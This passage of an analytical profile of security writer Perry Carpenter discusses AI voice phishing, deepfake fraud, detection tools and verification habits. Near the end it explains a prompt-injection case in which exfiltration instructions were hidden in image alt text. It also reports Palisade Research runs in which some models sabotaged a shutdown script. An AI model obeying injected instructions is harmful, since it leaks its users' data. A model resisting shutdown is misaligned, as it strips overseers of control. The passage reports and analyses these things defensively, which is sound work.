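The employees at the other end of Carpenter's calls had no such task. They thought they were handling a work call from someone with a plausible reason to ring. Their behavior is little evidence about the Turing test because, as Carpenter's own 2021 remark about card tricks explains, they didn't look for a trick they didn't expect. Some of them may also have had doubts. According to McKay, the organizers neither warn the companies beforehand nor debrief them afterward, partly to protect the workers who answered. Carpenter is judging by how the targets sounded when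 he says they "had no inkling" they were talking to a machine, and an employee could have found the voice strange and answered anyway.

The Turing test is too strict a standard for fraud, though, because its judges are trying to detect a machine. Criminals phone busy people who aren't thinking about machines at all, and the match reproduced that situation quite well. Carpenter could have more easily defended the claim that an AI caller doesn't need to pass a Turing test.

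The best argument for taking AI callers seriously is the number of calls they could make. JC Carruthers told McKay that AI would let scammers work at scale without a call center full of people. Investigators can currently find those call centers and get the authorities to shut them down, because they have a physical location. An AI caller much worse than the Carrutherses could still do a lot of harm if it made thousands of calls at once for very little money. The match did not test this, since the AI had one booth and 22 minutes like everyone else.

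### The 2025 contest between AI callers

In 2025 the same organizers held a contest with only AI callers. Five teams took part, including a company that specializes in AI voice phishing and a YouTuber with nearly four million subscribers, according to DirectDefense's *Hacking the Human Voice*. Carpenter, Stephanie Carruthers and Rachel Tobac judged the contest. Team members could monitor their systems from the booth but could not speak during the calls. Two consultants from DirectDefense, a security company, won. Their AI persuaded one employee to visit a simulated phishing site and read back an error code from the page.

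This helps confirm that Carpenter and Flynn's result did not depend on one system or one afternoon. It adds nothing to the comparison with people, because no human team took part and the judges scored technical innovation and creativity as well as objectives. DirectDefense, which like KnowBe4 sells services to companies worried about this threat, concluded that humans are "remarkably vulnerable" to well-made AI voices.

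## FAIK and his views on deepfakes and AI agents, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, two months after the John Henry contest, Wiley published *FAIK*, Carpenter's third book. The title sounds like "fake" and contains the letters AI. The book is about what criminals and propagandists can do with generative AI, including making deepfakes, which are audio, video or images made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. It is for anyone who uses the internet, unlike his first two books, which he wrote for people who run security programs.

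According to John Mulhall's review in Irish Tech News, the first three chapters of *FAIK* explain AI and the media it can produce. The next four cover deception and crime, and the last three are about protecting yourself and the people around you. Each chapter opens with a short story and then explains the real techniques in it.

Carpenter's account of deception builds on the fast and slow thinking of his 2019 book. A scammer who provokes fear, hope or respect for authority can get a reaction before the victim has thought about the request. To interrupt this, Carpenter teaches four steps whose initials spell the title. He went through them again in KnowBe4's *Deepfake Detection & Defense Training for Organizations* (2026), a webinar:

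- Freeze: stop when a message produces a surge of emotion, and name the feeling.
- Analyze: work out what story the message tells, why it arrived and which emotions the sender may be exploiting.
- Investigate: check the claims and the sources.
- Know: confirm the answer and stay vigilant.

He is happy for employees to stop after the second step and report the message to the security team, which then investigates. The book also recommends SIFT, a media literacy routine with four steps: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace the claim to its original context.

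Reviewers liked the book. Mulhall found it engaging and balanced, and Morris, in *FAIK*, called the whole book brilliant. BetaNews' *Navigating the world of disinformation, deepfakes and AI-generated deception* praised its readable style and took its main lesson to be that the problem is more human nature than technology. It also mentioned links to sites where readers can practice spotting AI-generated images, a skill Carpenter had largely given up on by 2026. None of the reviewers tested whether readers get better at avoiding scams.

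### The podcast, the new titles and the new products

Carpenter and Mason Amadeus, his co-host on *Digital Folklore*, started *The FAIK Files* as a companion series with an episode for each chapter of *FAIK*. According to *FAIK miniseries sneak peek*, each episode opened with a dramatized reading of the chapter's fictional scene, and the hosts then discussed the subject. A weekly show about AI followed, starting on November 29, 2024. In February 2026, Amadeus announced on the show that it would come out every two weeks, with more interviews and experiments.

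Carpenter's job title changed twice in this period. His Finextra biography, written after the book, lists him as Chief Human Risk Management Strategist. Human risk management is the industry's newer name for measuring and reducing the security risk from people's behavior. He still used that title in the webinar he recorded in early 2026, but by late May he was Chief Deception Strategist.

The second change came as KnowBe4 was adding products to counter AI deception. One lets a customer make deepfakes of its own executives to test its staff. An administrator uploads a video of an executive, such as the finance chief, and picks one of several scripts. The software clones the voice and alters the lips to match. In a sample from the webinar, a manager praises the employee's "remarkable dedication" and asks for a call back. This is followed by an explanation that the video was a deepfake and that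 flattery was the bait.

Customers can't write their own scripts. Carpenter gives a sensible reason in Cyber Crime Junkies' *Why Deepfake Voice Cloning Works Even When You're Suspicious*, an interview from around the start of 2026. If a fake video of a finance chief announcing a merger leaked, it could move the share price. He also admits that KnowBe4 was not the first in its market to offer such a tool. He gives no figures on whether the tool reduces fraud. Such figures would be useful because researchers have found only small effects from simulated phishing.

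### Asking what the sender wants

Carpenter thinks people should worry less about whether a video or voice is real and more about what the sender wants. In the Cyber Crime Junkies interview, he reduces this to two questions: what does it make me feel, and what is it meant to make me do or believe? A video of a cat on a trampoline isn't meant to make the viewer do or believe anything, so it hardly matters whether the cat is real.

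His reason is that visible flaws no longer identify a fake. In many deepfakes the footage is real, and only the voice and mouth are faked. A viewer who thinks the blinking looks fake may be seeing the person's real blinking. Dropped frames and bad sound are also common on genuine video calls.

His best example is a fake news report from October 2025, in which Catherine Connolly appeared to withdraw from Ireland's presidential election a few days before the vote, which she won. The report combined altered footage of a newsreader, Connolly and a reporter on location. Carpenter noticed that a supporter's shout sounded too close to the microphone and that the background noise changed while the reporter spoke, but he pointed out that a second microphone or a poor connection could explain both.

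Research on voices supports him. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), participants mistook a cloned voice for the real person's in about four cases out of five. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they recognized the artificial ones only about 60% of the time. Employees who aren't expecting a clone would probably do worse. Cloning has also become easier. Carpenter says a few seconds of audio are now enough to copy a voice's texture, though copying its rhythm takes 30 seconds to a few minutes.

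But asking what the sender wants doesn't catch every scam. In The FAIK Files' *Prompt Wars, AI Cognition & Video Deception* (2025), Carpenter described a demonstration in which he uploaded a selfie to ChatGPT, which identified the titles of books on his shelves and suggested how a criminal might use details in the photo. He then had it write a script for a cloned voice message about an overdue $4,800 vendor payment, with a follow-up email and an invoice. The script mentioned an event the following week, and he happened to be going to one.

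If someone in accounts receives that message, the sender is asking them to pay an invoice, which is an ordinary part of the job. A calm request for a plausible amount needn't provoke strong emotion either, so the employee may never reach the first step of Carpenter's routine.

Calling Carpenter back on a number the company already has would probably expose the scam, however good the voice was. If the company requires that call for every new payee or change of bank details, the employee doesn't have to be suspicious to make it. Slowing down helps mainly by leaving time for such a check, since thinking longer about a perfect imitation gives the employee no new evidence.

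Carpenter tells companies to have a second person verify important requests. He also suggests asking a caller about something only the real person would know, such as a book they recently recommended, and says a question like that stopped a recent fraud attempt. Such a question is weaker than a callback, since a criminal who has read the victim's email may know the answer. Carpenter also supports family code words, although he says they feel awkward to most people. In 2025 he and Amadeus promoted a National Cybersecurity Alliance campaign for them.

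Carpenter's shorter advice to Fowler omits the checks and says the best thing society can do is "learn to slow down and ask a critical question". The 2017 university experiment with mindfulness training gives some support to pausing, but I would put the callback first for a company that moves money.

### Detection software

In March 2025 Carpenter posted a video titled "I Tested Five Deepfake Detectors—They ALL FAILED". He called the results disappointing and hid some of the vendors' names. His post doesn't include error rates or the number of clips he used. In later interviews he said the tools passed some fakes as real and flagged some real recordings as fake. He has repeated the test since, and in early 2026 he said many tools were about as accurate as a coin toss.

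Without the numbers, "coin toss" is only an impression. Carpenter makes deepfakes for a living and sometimes tried to beat the software, so his clips may be harder to detect than a typical scammer's. His results still show that a persistent amateur can get past these tools, and he is right that criminals can be persistent too.

More systematic work supports this. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected political deepfakes from social media and ran detectors from universities, government and industry on them. Most of the detectors struggled. Columbia Journalism Review's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection Technology in 2025* likewise reports that detection has largely not kept up with newer image and video generators. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* covers tests of more than a dozen detectors and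 chatbots. In it, the researcher Mike Perkins says no tool will ever be 100% reliable.

An imperfect detector can be useful, but false alarms are a serious problem when fakes are rare. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time on both real and fake calls, and one call in 1,000 is fake. In 100,000 calls, it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 4,995 genuine callers, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct. A company could reasonably respond to a warning with a callback, but not by hanging up. This fits Carpenter's view that a detector's result is a "good data point" rather than a yes or no.

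He is more hopeful about live video calls. Software can check the voice, dropped frames, room acoustics and signs of a living face at once, and an impostor has to pass every check for the whole call. Hany Farid, a deepfake researcher at UC Berkeley, also said live fakes are easier to detect than well-made files, according to the March 2026 episode notes for Carpenter's *The FAIK Files*. Farid has a company in this field, so he too has a commercial interest.

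Carpenter considers job interviews a good use for live deepfake detection. KnowBe4 once hired a North Korean worker who had applied under a false identity, although only the photograph was a deepfake.

But criminals can avoid a long live call. Carpenter told Fowler that they could appear on camera for 30 seconds, complain about the hotel Wi-Fi, then turn the camera off and continue by chat. They can also send a recording. Jason Thatcher, whose company Breacher.ai stages deepfake attacks to test employers, said in The FAIK Files' *Attack Your Company with Deepfakes* that recordings such as voicemail were working better than live video. Detection is therefore most promising for long live calls, which criminals have the most reason to avoid.

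### Cheap fakes and long-planned attacks

Carpenter expects most deepfake fraud to be low-effort, because scammers want the best return for the least work. He also expects "a weapons-grade deception or two" that criminals spend weeks or months preparing. He thinks anything that now arrives as a phishing email will have a deepfake version.

The tools are cheap. Carpenter says the ones he demonstrates cost no more than $20 a month. In January 2024, before the New Hampshire primary, tens of thousands of voters got a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. The man who made the audio received $150.

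A voice deepfake doesn't have to be performed live, as a case that came to light in October 2025 shows. During a takeover of the security company Darktrace, staff received voicemails in their chief executive's cloned voice while she was in a meeting. Carpenter thinks the attackers used ringless voicemail, a marketing service that puts a recording in someone's inbox without the phone ringing. Recipients can't question a recording, and the sender can redo it until it sounds right.

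It is harder to say how common such attacks are. In the webinar, Carpenter cited a Gartner survey in which 62% of organizations had experienced a deepfake attack in the previous 12 months. That figure combines impersonation on calls with attempts to fool automated face or voice checks, and it doesn't separate failed attempts from successful ones. Companies can also report only the attacks they noticed. When KnowBe4 announced its deepfake training, it cited its own finding that 32% of cybersecurity leaders had seen an increase in deepfake incidents.

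Neither survey figure tests Carpenter's prediction about low-effort and elaborate attacks, because neither survey separates attacks by effort. When the host of Cyber Crime Junkies mentioned a 2,000% rise in deepfakes, Carpenter replied that percentages look enormous when the count starts from almost nothing.

### Disbelief and the liar's dividend

Carpenter's main political worry is that people will start to accept fakes that suit their opinions and dismiss real videos that don't. Researchers call the advantage this gives dishonest people the liar's dividend. For example, a politician caught on camera can say the recording is a deepfake, and supporters have an excuse to agree.

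Carpenter went too far when he told Fowler that only the deceiver gains from the existence of deepfakes. Connolly could deny her supposed withdrawal more easily because voters had heard of deepfakes. Public doubt protects victims of fakes as well as liars, and it is unclear which it protects more often. Carpenter cites no experiment on this, so his forecast of a society with "default disbelief" is plausible but untested.

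Carpenter's teaching could add to the problem. If people learn that neither their eyes nor software can identify a fake, some will conclude that they may as well believe what they like. People also need ways to confirm that something is real. One option is C2PA, a standard for attaching signed information about a file's origin, which Farid discussed on the podcast. Carpenter warns against relying on watermarks in AI-generated video because they are easy to remove. That objection applies less to credentials on genuine recordings, since an honest publisher wants to keep them. A missing credential still wouldn't show that a video is fake, because most real videos don't have one.

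### Deceiving AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks such as reading email, searching files or making purchases. In an interview at KnowBe4's annual conference (Techstrong TV, 2026), Carpenter discussed the need to protect both employees and agents. KnowBe4 now sells security for both groups, which it collectively calls the "digital workforce".

The comparison with employees has a sound basis. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Paul Vann of the security company Validia described a real case on Carpenter's podcast in March 2026. Instructions to send data out were hidden in an image's alt text, the written description on a web page for people who can't see the image.

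Amadeus had discussed this weakness a year earlier, when he presented a game in which players write competing prompts for the same model. The game's creator argued that language models struggle to separate text they should analyze from instructions they should obey. An employee, by contrast, can usually tell that "send me the customer list" in a stranger's document isn't an order from the boss.

That difference limits how far Carpenter's methods for people apply to AI agents. Telling an agent to slow down doesn't give it a reliable way to identify who wrote an instruction. Restricting what it can open, and requiring a person to approve payments or data transfers, would limit the damage even when the deception works. These measures are closer to the second-person checks he recommends for employees than to awareness training.

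### Wider AI risk

Carpenter regularly covers AI safety research on the podcast, mostly as a commentator. In April 2025 he said he didn't expect AI to "become Skynet and destroy the world", referring to the machine villain of the *Terminator* films. He was more afraid that AI would help people do terrible things to each other. In the same episode he praised Anthropic's work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

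He expressed a similar view in The FAIK Files' *Is AI Getting Too Real?* (2025), which discussed an experiment by Palisade Research. The researchers told models to allow a shutdown, gave them a series of math problems, and warned them partway through that the machine would shut down. Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the shutdown script, in 12, 7 and 1 of 100 runs. The Claude, Gemini and Grok models complied every time. When the researchers removed the instruction to allow a shutdown, Claude interfered in 3 runs and Gemini in 9.

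Carpenter questioned a headline that called this a "Skynet moment". He suggested that a model told to finish its tasks might treat a shutdown as an error. He said this before Amadeus told him about the explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. That instruction makes a simple misunderstanding less likely. But Carpenter also said that even a 1% failure rate would be unacceptable in systems that handle billions of transactions a day. At a billion transactions, that would be 10 million failures a day, although a rate from one artificial test may not hold in ordinary use.

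He has said much less about regulation. In April 2025 he complained that the United States had decided it no longer cared about "trust and safety", the industry's term for preventing harmful uses of its products, and that companies were loosening their restrictions as a result. He did not propose a law or policy in response.
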